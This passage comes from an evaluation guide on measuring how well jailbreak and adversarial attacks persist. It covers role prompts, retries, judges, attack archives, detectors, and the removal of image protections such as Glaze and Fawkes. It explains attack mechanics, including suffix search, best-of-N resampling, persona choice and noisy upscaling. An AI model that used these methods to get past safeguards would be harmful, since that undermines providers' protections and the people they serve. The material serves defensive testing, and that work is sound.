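Companies rarely give chatbots anxious personalities, so Park and colleagues also tested 15 role prompts that assign everyday jobs, such as English tutor or backend engineer. They drew these at random from a filtered public collection. With the suffix search on Llama 2 13B, the default ASR was 14%. The largest drop was 10 percentage points, with the performance engineer prompt, and the largest rise was 50, with the philosophy tutor prompt.

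If all the roles were used equally often, the attack's persistence would be 24.5% and its retention 1.75. An attacker who can write the system prompt, as a paying developer often can, would choose the philosophy tutor role, so the figure to plan for is 64%.

Testing with an empty system prompt can understate a model's vulnerability. Llama 2 7B had an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% by default, but all 15 roles raised it, to between 10% and 86%. The data analyst role raised it to 74% but lowered Llama 2 13B's ASR from 14% to 12%. These results would be hard to predict from the wording of the prompts, so a company has to test the system prompt it will use.

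The models in this study have 7 to 13 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers ran them without the filters that surround commercial products, and did not test conversation history, memory or tool use. Larger and newer models may be steadier or less steady.

### Where the model stands on refusal

Park and colleagues looked inside the model for an explanation. Ball and colleagues had found that a suffix tends to work when it pushes the model's internal representation away from refusal. Park's team asked whether a system prompt changes where the representation starts:

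1. They took Llama 2 13B, the suffix search, six states and 50 requests, which gives 300 cases.
2. In each case they recorded the model's internal representation just before it began to answer.
3. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict from this representation whether the jailbreak would succeed.
4. The classifier's weights define a direction. They measured how far along it each case lay, then averaged the 50 cases in each state.

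The classifier's AUC was about 0.97, and states further along the direction had higher ASRs, with a correlation of 0.94. On this account, a system prompt can move the model closer to or further from complying before it reaches the attack, so the same suffix may succeed with one system prompt and fail with another. Many of the failures would then be thin-margin failures.

The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not move the representation along the direction to see whether the outcome changed. They also trained the classifier on successes and failures, so states with more successes will tend to lie further along the direction almost by construction. The 15 role prompts are a better test because the classifier had not seen them. On those prompts, the AUC was 0.89 and the correlation was 0.61, so the direction captures something general, mixed with features specific to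 the persona prompts.

They also reran the suffix search for each persona. The ASR never changed by more than 12 points, and for Llama 2 7B under the neurotic persona it fell from 54% to 42%. On average about 80% of the new suffixes on that model were identical to the old ones, so the search had hardly adapted. These results are therefore weak evidence that knowing the system prompt gives an attacker no advantage. An attacker who rewrote the whole prompt to suit the role might do better.

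### Trying the same prompt more than once

At any temperature above 0, an attacker can resend a prompt and hope for a different answer. Like a false road sign, the prompt has to work only once. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, all $K$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If a prompt succeeds with probability $p = 1\%$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 400. A prompt that looks harmless in a single test can therefore be almost certain to succeed for an attacker who automates repeated tries.

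The formula fails in several situations:

- The responses are copies. At temperature 0, or when a service stores and reuses its answers, 90 tries may be one try repeated. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends a check that takes one line of code: for each request, divide the number of different responses by the number of tries. The typical value should be close to 1.
- The attacker learns. Someone who rewrites the prompt after each refusal raises $p$ as they go.
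- The defender reacts. If the provider blocks the account after five refusals, the sixth try never happens.
- The requests differ. A model may answer some requests easily and others never, and a single average $p$ hides this.

The last problem affects almost every benchmark. Suppose the average success rate is 1% per try, but half the requests have a rate of 2% and the other half have a rate of zero. After 90 tries the ASR is 42%, compared with 60% from the formula, because repeated tries never succeed on the second half.

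Applying the formula to each request separately causes the opposite error. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing all 100 tries. The tester would record its rate as zero and predict that it will never succeed, although it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with both errors by assuming that success rates vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. A tester collects $n$ responses per request, fits the curve, and predicts the ASR at a larger number of tries $N$:

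$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is one of the two parameters of the fitted curve, and a small $\alpha$ means that many requests have success rates close to zero. If the ASR is 60% at 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the predicted ASR at 1,000 tries is 84%. If every request had the same success rate, the prediction would be over 99.9%.

In tests on 159 requests with three attacks, two models and two judges, the method used 100 responses per request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000 responses. Its predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points when the simple formula was applied to each request. Each fitted curve holds only for the set of requests, attack, model and judge it was fitted to.

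The number of tries can also change which attack appears more successful. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a model trained to write suffixes had a higher ASR on the first try than random changes to letters and capitalization, but the random changes were ahead by the 15th try. After 1,000 tries, their ASR was 93%, compared with 75% for the suffixes. Both attacks make a new prompt for each try. When a tester resends the same prompt, only the model's sampling varies, so the success rate may level off sooner.

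Temperature also interacts with the system prompt. In Park's experiments on Llama 2 7B, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the suffix search's success rate from 2% to 20% in the default state. It narrowed the gaps between personas under the suffix search but widened them under the genetic search. Testing system prompts only at temperature 0, and temperature only with an empty system prompt, would miss this interaction, so the tester has to vary the two together.

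### What the judge changes

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges on eight attacks, three open models and 50 requests. The first, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a larger language model that scores each response from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing it is. It gives refusals a zero and counts any score above 0.5 as a success.

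The judges' results differed most for attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data. These attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the scoring judge, ranking first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. Of the 50 Vicuna responses that the researchers reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor help.

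The scoring judge is stricter than the classifier on some attacks but not all. Attacks that wrap the request in a fictional scenario had an ASR of zero under the classifier and 37.3% under the scoring judge. Changing the judge can therefore reorder the attacks as well as raise or lower all the scores.

A strict judge can also be wrong in the other direction. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, labelled 330 responses by hand, leaving out all refusals, and counted a response as a success only if it fully answered the harmful request. They then ran eight published judging methods on the same responses:

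| Judging method | Accuracy | Share of real successes found |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring for refusal, specificity and convincingness | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| A safety filter that found no successes | 77.9% | 0% |
| The most lenient method | 29.1% | 98.6% |

Accuracy alone is a poor guide, as the second row shows. Only 73 of the 330 responses were real successes, so a judge that labelled every response a failure would be right 78% of the time. The method in the first row uses the same criteria as Nguyen's scoring judge, but with a different model. If Nguyen's judge misses successes in the same way, 2.7% may be too low for the translation attacks. The reviewed Vicuna responses suggest that this figure is still much closer to the truth than 96.0%.

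A tester can estimate the damage from a judge's errors with a small set of human labels. If the true success rate is $s$, the judge reports

$$\text{reported ASR} = t\,s + f\,(1-s)$$

where $t$ is the share of real successes that it recognises and $f$ is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On 100 responses with human labels, Park and colleagues found that $t$ was 86.8% for both GPT-4 and keyword matching, but $f$ was 4.8% for GPT-4 and 53.2% for keywords. With a true rate of 20%, GPT-4 would report about 21% and keyword matching about 60%. Both error rates change with the style of the responses, so the tester needs labels for every type of attack.

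Using a language model as the judge adds randomness to the results. Monteuuis and colleagues asked such judges for up to ten verdicts and counted a success only if every verdict was "harmful". Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was 0, so it came from the judge and not from the attacks, although they call it a correction for lucky successes. At a higher temperature, a judge that calls a response harmful 90% of the time would return ten "harmful" verdicts in a row only 35% of the time. For one attack spread over several messages, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut the ten-verdict ASR from 86% to 32%. Setting the temperature to 0 avoids this randomness, but the judge can still be consistently wrong.

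### When tries and judge errors combine

Judging errors accumulate with the number of tries. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, then after 50 tries it will record at least one success for about 39% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The same judge would look excellent when checked on single responses.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. In their main benchmark, the attack success rate (ASR) had been zero under all three judges with one response per request. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the scoring judge. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. One of the researchers read the responses informally and estimated the real figure at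 about 42%.

Unaltered requests reached an ASR of 42% without a jailbreak, so when measuring attack gain, the baseline needs the same number of tries as the attack. Suppose an attack reaches an ASR of 60% with 100 tries. Compared with unaltered requests tried once, which have an ASR near zero, the gain looks like 60 points. Compared with unaltered requests tried 100 times, it could be closer to 18.

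Changing the number of tries also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna. The fictional-scenario attack had an ASR of 32% with one response per request, while an attack that rephrases the request over several rounds had 64% with five separate searches. With five responses for the first attack and a single search for the second, the rates were 66% and 16%. The researchers changed both the number of searches and the number of responses for the rephrasing attack, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

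The rise from 32% to 66% also shows the problem with a single average rate. If each request had a 32% chance on each try, the rate after five tries would have been 85%. The observed rate was lower, as one would expect if some requests are much harder than others.

### A test grid

Suppose the pharmacy from the earlier example wants to know whether a frozen set of 50 prompts will work on its chatbot. The grid below covers what it needs to vary:

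| Setting | Values to test | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The website's, the app's, a rewording of each, and none | The pharmacy |
| History | Empty; a recorded ordinary conversation; a conversation in which the chatbot has already refused | The user |
| Temperature | The product's own, with 0 as a control | The pharmacy |
| Number of tries | Every number up to 100 | The user, until the pharmacy blocks the account |
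| Judge | Two automatic judges, with people checking a sample | The tester |

As before, the pharmacy should average over its own settings and take the worst case over the user's. A company that sells access to a model and lets customers write the system prompt and set the temperature should move those two rows into the user's column.

The last two rows need no extra responses if the tester saves everything. Any number of judges can score the same saved text. If $s$ of the $M$ saved responses to a request are successes, the chance that $K$ of them chosen at random include at least one is

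$$1-\binom{M-s}{K}\Big/\binom{M}{K}$$

With 2 successes in 100 responses, for example, an attacker with ten tries has a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. Averaging this chance over the requests gives the ASR for every $K$ up to $M$, without assuming that all requests are equally hard. Estimating the ASR for $K$ above $M$ requires a model such as the one from Feng and colleagues.

The other rows multiply the number of responses needed. Testing the 50 frozen prompts and the 50 unaltered requests behind them under five system prompts and three histories, with 100 responses each, takes 150,000 responses at one temperature. The pharmacy could instead collect ten responses for every combination (15,000) and then 90 more only for those that use the website's or app's real system prompt with an empty history (18,000). It should choose which combinations get the extra responses before seeing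 any results.

For each cell, the tester should record:

1. The model's exact version, its numerical precision and the format in which it receives messages.
2. The full system prompt and every earlier message.
3. The temperature, any other limits on sampling, the random seed and the maximum length of a response.
4. The state in which the attacker made each prompt, which is the reference condition for retention.
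5. The number of tries, the rule for stopping early, and the share of responses that differ from one another.
6. The judge's version, instructions, temperature and threshold, and whether the attacker used the same judge to build the attack.
7. The judge's error rates against human labels for each type of attack, plus a human check of the response that made each request count as broken.
8. The result for the unaltered requests under the same settings and with the same number of tries.
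9. Errors, blocked accounts and empty replies, counted separately from refusals.

The tester should also keep the result for each request, because an attack can have an ASR of 20% under each of two system prompts but succeed on completely different requests. Someone who can change the history or the role can succeed on both sets.

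## Repeating the test as models and data change

The pharmacy's grid describes its chatbot in one month. If the provider then replaces the model or the pharmacy adds a filter, the 50 frozen prompts may work more or less often than before. The pharmacy can measure any change by keeping the prompts and running them again, provided the test itself stays the same.

### Keeping an archive of attacks

An attack archive stores a set of fixed attacks with everything a tester needs to rerun them. Besides the settings listed for the grid, it includes each attack's exact text or file, the forbidden request behind it, the hours it took to make, and its family, such as role-play or translation. The family matters because 40 attacks may come from only five templates, so one new filter could stop eight of them at once.

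Each rerun has the same steps:

1. Run the archive when the provider announces a new version, and also once a month, since providers update some models silently.
2. If the old version is still available, run the archive on it the same day. A drop on both versions means that the test has changed.
3. Send the unaltered harmful requests too, along with some harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would otherwise look like a well-defended one.
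4. Score every response with the same judge and save the text.
5. Keep the attacks that fail, because a later version may bring them back.

The judge also has to stay frozen, so it should be a model that the tester holds a copy of, because a judge that runs on a company's servers can change without notice. If the tester has to replace the judge, the new one should rescore all the saved responses. Suppose the old judge counts 40 successes in month 0 and 10 in month 6, which is 25%, and a stricter new judge counts only 6 in month 6. Dividing those 6 by the old judge's 40 gives 15%. If the new judge counts only 24 successes in month 0, including the same 6 attacks, the correct figure is 6/24, which is still 25%.

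A new model may also write in a different style, so people should label a small sample of responses at every date.

### Survival, and what it leaves out

Survival is the share of archived attacks that still work:

$$\text{survival}(t) = \frac{\text{attacks that worked in month } 0 \text{ and work in month } t}{\text{attacks that worked in month } 0}$$

Here is an invented archive:

| | Month 0 | Month 3 | Month 6 |
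|---|---|---|---|
| Archived attacks that work | 40 | 28 | 10 |
| Survival | 100% | 70% | 25% |
| 95% confidence interval | | 55–82% | 14–40% |

The intervals assume that the attacks fail independently, so with only five templates they would be wider.

In month 6, the tester also remakes the attacks for the new version, and 36 of the 40 (90%) succeed. The model is therefore almost as vulnerable as before to anyone willing to write new attacks, although people who copy old prompts from a forum are less of a threat because only 25% of the old attacks still work.

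The archive contains only successful attacks, which complicates the comparison with month 0. If the attacker originally tried 50 requests and broke 40, the starting rate was 80%, not 100%. The tester should remake attacks for all 50. If 36 of the old 40 and 4 of the other 10 now succeed, the rate is still 80%, and the vulnerability hasn't shrunk by that measure. The tester should also compare the time spent. If an attack took ten minutes to make in month 0 and takes three hours in month 6, the attacker's job has become harder even though the success rate is the same.

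Selecting attacks because they succeeded also makes them appear to fade when nothing has changed. An attack that works half the time may enter the archive after one lucky success, and then has a 50% chance of failing the next day. The tester can measure this effect by immediately rerunning the archive on the month-0 version. If 36 of the 40 attacks work again, 10% failed by chance, and the month-3 result is better described as 28 out of 36, or 78%. Requiring several successes before an attack enters the archive also reduces the problem.

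Testers should add new attacks as separate batches. Suppose they add 40 in month 3, and 20 still work in month 6. That batch lost half its attacks in three months, while the original batch lost 30% in its first three. The changes between months 3 and 6 probably disrupted attacks more than the earlier changes did, although the new attacks may also have been more fragile.

A developer who has the archive may train the next model on it, and the survival rate then partly reflects how well the model learned those particular prompts. To check for this, the tester can split the archive at random and give the developer only one half. If 2 of the 20 shared attacks survive but 14 of the 20 withheld ones do, the update mostly taught the model to recognise the prompts it had seen.

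### A fixed detector facing new jailbreaks

An archive keeps the attacks fixed while the system changes. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) instead kept the system fixed while the attacks changed. They trained a detector to recognise jailbreaks before they reach the chatbot, then tested it on newer jailbreaks without updating it.

Their data cover February to December 2023 and contain 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries. The harmless queries come from real chat logs, but most of the jailbreaks are simulated. The researchers created about 3,000 of them by drawing at random from 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. They drew ten prompts for each day and attached a different harmful request to each. Half the time they favoured the prompts with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half the time those gaining votes fastest,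 to imitate experienced users. Most of the other jailbreaks came from forums, and the researchers sorted these by hand.

They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless queries, and compared the share of jailbreaks that it caught:

| Detector | All later months | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month, then frozen | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Retrained every week on its own labels | 99.7% | 99.7% |

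The frozen detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% by the end. For the retrained version, the current detector labelled each week's prompts, and the researchers trained the next detector on all the prompts so far, treating those labels as correct. The retrained version matched a detector retrained on human labels for every prompt.

Retraining a detector on its own labels works only if most of those labels are right, so the detector must start out accurate and the data must change slowly. A detector given human labels for only the first week, then retrained weekly on its own labels, caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a threshold that flagged 0.3% of harmless queries. With continued human labelling, it caught 99.8%. When it was retrained monthly on its own labels, it caught 95.6%, almost the same as with no retraining (95.5%). Retraining only on the half of the data that the detector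 was least sure about was also no better than not retraining.

The simulation is probably easier for a detector than live traffic. The same 76 templates keep returning with new requests attached, so a detector retrained each week has often seen a template before. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector. Their results support regular retraining against jailbreaks that spread by copying, but give little evidence about whether it works against people who reword a prompt until it gets through.

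Even in their own tests, the retrained detector did poorly on entirely new kinds of attack. It caught only 10% of the successful jailbreaks from AutoDAN, an automated attack, and 14% of those from the suffix search GCG. A second method, which they call active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. When a response looks harmful, active monitoring tests whether the attack persists across requests. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, attaches the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests, and checks whether it draws out at least five kinds of harm. Active monitoring was less accurate than the retrained detector on ordinary jailbreaks, but it doesn't need to have seen similar attacks before.

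### When nobody can recall the attack

A jailbreak's author can rewrite it after a model update, but someone who posts an altered photograph can't change the copies other people have already downloaded. Some privacy tools rely on such alterations.

Fawkes and LowKey are programs that slightly alter a person's photographs before they go online. A company that gathers photographs from the web uses a model to turn each one into a list of numbers, and identifies a new face by finding the stored photograph with the nearest numbers. The alteration changes the numbers for the stored photographs, so the nearest match to a new, unaltered picture of the same person, perhaps from a security camera, is a photograph of someone else. Here the person seeking privacy is the attacker, and the face-recognition model is the target.

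Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that this protection can't last:

1. The user has to choose the alteration before the company chooses its model.
2. The company keeps the photographs, so it can apply any later model to them.
3. Faces change slowly. A model that learned someone's face at 20 can recognise it at 30, so old photographs stay useful for years.
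4. One later model that ignores the old alteration is therefore enough to undo it, and a better alteration on new photographs doesn't help, because the company can just use the old ones.

The fourth step has a simple mathematical form. Let $S(a,m)$ be the error rate that alteration $a$ causes on model $m$, and let $M_t$ be all the models available by time $t$. A company that can tell which model works best leaves the user with

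$$\text{protection}(t) = \min_{m \in M_t} S(a,m)$$

New models only add to $M_t$, so the minimum over $M_t$ can fall but not rise. Averaging over models, as the persistence formula does, would overstate the protection because the user's opponent chooses the model.

To test the argument, the researchers used over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each trial, they simulated one celebrity altering all their online pictures, then measured how often a model misidentified that person in unaltered pictures. They averaged the results over 20 celebrities. Against an ordinary model, the tools raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

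They then gave the company two ways to respond. In the first, it ran the public tools on other people's photographs and trained the model to treat the altered and unaltered versions alike. The error rate for protected users fell to that of everyone else. The company could do this by using the tools as any customer would, without seeing how they work. In the second, a separate classifier could detect altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, so the company could discard them if it had unaltered photographs of the same person.

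In the other, the company switched models. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate on only one model, the surrogate used to design it. Version 1.0 caused a 100% error rate on its new surrogate and worked on several established models, but failed on a newer one, MagFace. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed on a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces.

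MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. These results are therefore better evidence about transfer to a different model than about changes over time. An experiment with ordinary photographs tests this more directly. Researchers made adversarial examples on four of the leading ImageNet classifiers of 2015. The examples transferred well to other models of that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

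An updated tool can't protect users who already relied on the old one. When half of a person's photographs carried the original Fawkes alteration and half carried version 1.0, the error rate on the surrogate for version 1.0 was 6%, compared with 100% when all of them carried the new version. The old alteration hardly affects that model, so it can still identify the person from those photographs. Even a single unaltered photograph greatly weakened the protection.

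A company might hesitate to use a more robust model if it were less accurate on ordinary pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the more accurate model first and the robust one only when the match was weak, which happened for fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures. Together, the two models were at least as accurate as the more accurate one alone.

The test was easier for the company than real use in some ways, because the pictures were tidy and aligned and only one person at a time was protected. But it favored the user by counting only the top match, whereas police might accept a list of 50 candidates. The argument about who moves last depends on the company having kept the photographs and on better models continuing to appear, not on these details.

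### Protecting artists' styles

Artists face the same problem. Anyone can fine-tune an image generator on a few of an artist's pictures and then use it to make new ones in that style. Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth add small alterations to an artwork so that a generator trained on it learns the wrong style or produces poor images.

Researchers have repeatedly disputed whether these alterations last. In 2023, another team published IMPRESS, a method for removing them. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), from the team that made Glaze, reports several limitations found in the team's own tests with the IMPRESS code. One was that IMPRESS had little effect on work by artists who were not already famous enough to be in the generator's training data.

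*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a test designed to meet that objection. The researchers chose five historical and five contemporary artists, protected 18 images by each, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. They generated pictures for ten prompts per artist, after trying to remove the protection in one of four ways. Five online workers then compared each picture with one from a generator trained on the unprotected art.

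The success rate is the share of workers who preferred the picture made from protected art. If the protection did nothing, the two pictures would be equally good and the rate would be 50%. Perfect protection would bring it close to zero.

Glaze lost much of its effect under a different fine-tuning script, even though no one had tried to remove it. With a standard script from the software platform Hugging Face, the workers preferred the picture made from protected art 30% of the time, while Glaze's own evaluation implies at most 10% by this measure. The two scripts differed only in details such as the software library and training settings, which a forger would choose without the artist knowing.

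The most effective removal method needed no access to the generator's internals. The makers of Glaze had found that their protection survived compressing an image and then enlarging it with an upscaler, a program that adds detail. Hönig and colleagues noticed that the upscaler had been trained on images containing random noise, so they added noise instead of compressing the image. This "noisy upscaling" had a median success rate above 40% against all three tools, with similar rates for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%).

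When the forger could choose the best of the four methods for each picture, the results beat the pictures made from unprotected art. That comparison favours the forger because the generator using unprotected art got only one try, and because workers' ratings decided which of the forger's four tries to keep, so some were chosen by luck. Protection varied a lot between artists and seemed strongest for those whose style the generator imitated poorly even without protection.

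The workers were not artists, and most artists the team approached were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary viewers are potential buyers, so their judgement matters to an artist's income.

### The tool makers' reply

The Glaze team reproduced part of the result, finding that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. They objected that upscaling also destroys detail in the artwork, especially in faces and textured or high-contrast pictures, so a forger who removes the protection also loses some of the style. But they had first tested their own implementation, and after receiving the original code they added that it gave better images than theirs, which weakens the objection. They released version 2.1 with changes aimed at this attack.

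Their larger disagreement is about whether imperfect protection is worth having. Glaze's developers compare it with antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful although attackers eventually get past each version, and they say artists can treat their images again after an update. Hönig and colleagues answer that a forger may already hold the old copies, and an update doesn't change those. Spam filters don't have this problem because they only need to block new messages.

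Glaze's value therefore depends on what the artist would do without it. An artist who has to post work online to find customers loses little by using it, apart from some visible changes to the pictures, and it may stop forgers who don't bother to remove the protection. An artist who would otherwise have kept a portfolio private may be worse off, because Glaze gives them a reason to publish it. The Glaze website warns that the tool is "not a permanent solution" and cites Radiya-Dixit and colleagues.

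The site also explains that the program is free but not open source, to make adaptive attacks harder. *LightShed*, a removal method presented in 2025, gets around this because it needs only what the tools give every user, like the adaptive company in the face-recognition experiment. According to the University of Cambridge, it learns what the alterations look like from images made with the public tools, then detects altered images and removes the alterations. It recognised 99.98% of images altered by another protective tool, NightShade, without flagging any unaltered ones, and its developers report success against Glaze as well.

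A tester can apply the archive method here, with one change. The altered images stay fixed, and at each date the tester tries every available model, training script and removal method. The tester then reports the lowest protection that any of them leaves, along with the date, because this minimum will only fall.

### Robust accuracy on shifted images

Ordinary inputs may change as new attacks appear. A defended image classifier may receive images taken with a different camera or in worse weather than its training images. The RobustBench ranking doesn't measure how much adversarial robustness remains after such a change, because its test images are of the same kind as the training images.

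In *OODRobustBench*, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 706 defended classifiers under 23 shifts in the images and six changes in the type of attack. The classifiers lost much of their robustness under these shifts. But a classifier's robust accuracy on ordinary test images was a good predictor of its robust accuracy on shifted ones, and the relationship was nearly linear.

When robust accuracy after a shift follows a straight line against ordinary robust accuracy, a tester can predict a new model's drop. Suppose that, for one shift, earlier models' robust accuracy was about 0.6 times the ordinary figure, minus 2 percentage points. A new model with 65% ordinary robust accuracy should then have about 37% on the shifted images. If it has 30%, it handles this shift unusually badly, and the tester should look for a reason. Even if it has the expected 37%, it has lost 28 points. The ordinary ranking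 is therefore a fair guide to which model will do better after a shift, but ordinary robust accuracy is a poor estimate of the accuracy that will remain.

### Detectors that also block harmless prompts

When the data shifts, a text filter's handling of harmless inputs can degrade as much as its detection of attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text meant to make a language model abandon the instructions of the application it runs in. The detector reads each input before the model does and blocks it if it looks like an attack.

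They trained three detectors themselves and tested four public ones. The attacks were fixed, and nobody adapted them to a detector. Besides an ordinary test set, the benchmark includes:

- 405 attacks with disguised characters, such as digits in place of letters, look-alike letters from other alphabets, or invisible characters
- 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, system prompts or instructions, of which 872 come from public collections and 600 were written for the benchmark
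- harmless prompts and attacks in a new format, either inside a data structure, surrounded by padding, or after a line that resembles a system prompt

| Detector | Disguised attacks caught | Harmless security-related prompts blocked | Harmless reformatted prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, trained by Shire and Kim | 98.7% | 38.3% | 81.1% |
| DistilBERT, trained by Shire and Kim | 98.8% | 47.0% | 78.3% |
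| Word-frequency model, trained by Shire and Kim | 96.5% | 40.9% | 79.2% |
| ProtectAI | 90.6% | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 97.0% | 80.4% | 100% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 32.4% | 15.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 48.4% | 18.0% | 22.2% |

Shire and Kim trained their detectors on the same kinds of disguise that the test uses, so the high scores in the first column show that these detectors recognise familiar disguises. The last two detectors, which look for harmful content more generally, block fewer harmless prompts but miss most of the disguised attacks.

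DeBERTa-v3 blocked 1.2% of harmless prompts on the ordinary test set and 81.1% of the reformatted prompts. The reformatted prompts came from the security-related set, where the detector already blocked 38.3% in their original format, so the new format added roughly 43 points.

Changing the subject matter led to both missed attacks and blocked harmless prompts. DistilBERT detected 43.5% of attacks phrased in programming terms, compared with over 99% in medicine, law and finance. In law, it also blocked about a quarter of harmless prompts, although that rate varied widely between training runs.

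Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on their own detectors and found none that kept $F_1$ (a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms) at 0.95 or above on the ordinary test while blocking at most 10% of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. The lowest average share blocked was 22.6%. DeBERTa-v3 was very confident about many of its mistakes, giving 32.1% of the harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

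They also tried retraining with 419 added harmless prompts that resemble attacks. DeBERTa-v3 then blocked 0.1% of the prompts they had written themselves, down from 48.1%, but it still blocked 31.0% of the prompts from public collections, down from 31.4%. A developer who tested only on prompts like the added ones would have thought retraining had solved the problem. Mismatched data also spoiled the benefit of adversarial training in the deepfake detectors tested under the DUMB scheme.

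These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the rates don't estimate how many ordinary customers a filter would block. But even the low error rate on ordinary prompts becomes a problem when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, Shire and Kim calculate that only 7% of the prompts DeBERTa-v3 blocks would be attacks, or about 13 blocked customers for every attacker.

The pharmacy should therefore run harmless messages whenever it reruns its archive, including some that look a little like attacks. Customers might write "ignore my last message" or "disregard the previous order", or paste in a formatted prescription record. If a new filter cuts the share of archived attacks that still work from 70% to 25% but also starts blocking these customers, part of the apparent gain in security comes from refusing to serve them.

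## Building a persistence benchmark and reporting its results

The pharmacy checks one chatbot with its own 50 prompts, whereas a benchmark is a standard test that different people run on different systems to compare the results. These comparisons give some people a reason to influence the outcome. A developer who has seen the test can train a model on it, and a researcher promoting a new attack can pick the settings where the attack does best.

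### Eight steps and what each one guards against

1. Test every input with and without the attack. Otherwise the system's ordinary failures count as successes for the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Vicuna 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak, the scoring judge counted 24% of them as successes. The suffix search raised this to 34%, a gain of only 10 points. Translating the requests into languages with little training data lowered it to 6%, so this "attack" made the model safer. The benchmark also needs harmless requests, as the attack archive does. Scale Labs' *Fortress*, which has over 1,000 adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons and terrorism, pairs each one with a harmless prompt and reports how often the model refuses those.

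2. Run the attacks over a grid of conditions. This guards against a result that holds in only one setting. The conditions and their shares of use come from the threat model, and the tester publishes the result for each cell. For a patch, the grid produces an operational envelope like AdvScene's.

3. Freeze one set of attacks. This track measures persistence, and it guards against a tester who adjusts an attack after seeing it fail. Each attack also needs a success rate in the condition its maker designed it for, measured on a fresh run.

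4. Remake the attacks for each system on a separate track, with the same budget every time. This guards against mistaking a blocked prompt for a secure system. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from an AI security nonprofit, describes such a track. FAR.AI combined more than 60 public techniques into 1,500 attacks per model and looked for "universal jailbreaks", which work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI puts the cost there above $14,200. That limit applies to this search method, and someone with a better technique might pay less.

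5. Hold out some conditions. Attackers can overfit to the published conditions, and so can defenders. It is best to hold out a whole kind of condition, such as one camera model or one company's chatbot. A secret test at 4 metres adds little if the public ones are at 3 and 5.

6. Keep some attacks private. This guards against developers who train on the test. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) examined 26 popular language-model benchmarks and found 57 ways in which benchmarks can mislead their users. It scores each benchmark on five dimensions, including longevity, and all 26 had a significant risk on at least one. Publishing a random half of the attacks lets outsiders check them, and the tester can compare the two halves as with the archive.

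7. Validate the judge against human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that judges encode different definitions of success, so the tester should write the definition before choosing the judge. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared four judges with human labels in two comparisons, using accuracy and Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that agrees with people no more often than chance, such as one that labels every response a failure. The judge from the HarmBench benchmark had a kappa of 0.64 in one comparison and 0.80 in the other, while a judge called ShieldLM had 0.34 and 0.57. The same judge can therefore be much less reliable on one set of responses than on another.

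8. Renew the benchmark on a schedule. This guards against a test made up of attacks that everyone has already blocked. Each new release should run the old version and the new one on some of the same systems, so that a changed score doesn't get mistaken for a changed system. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, suggests reporting ASR for each family of attacks whenever a developer releases a model.

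### A case: the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

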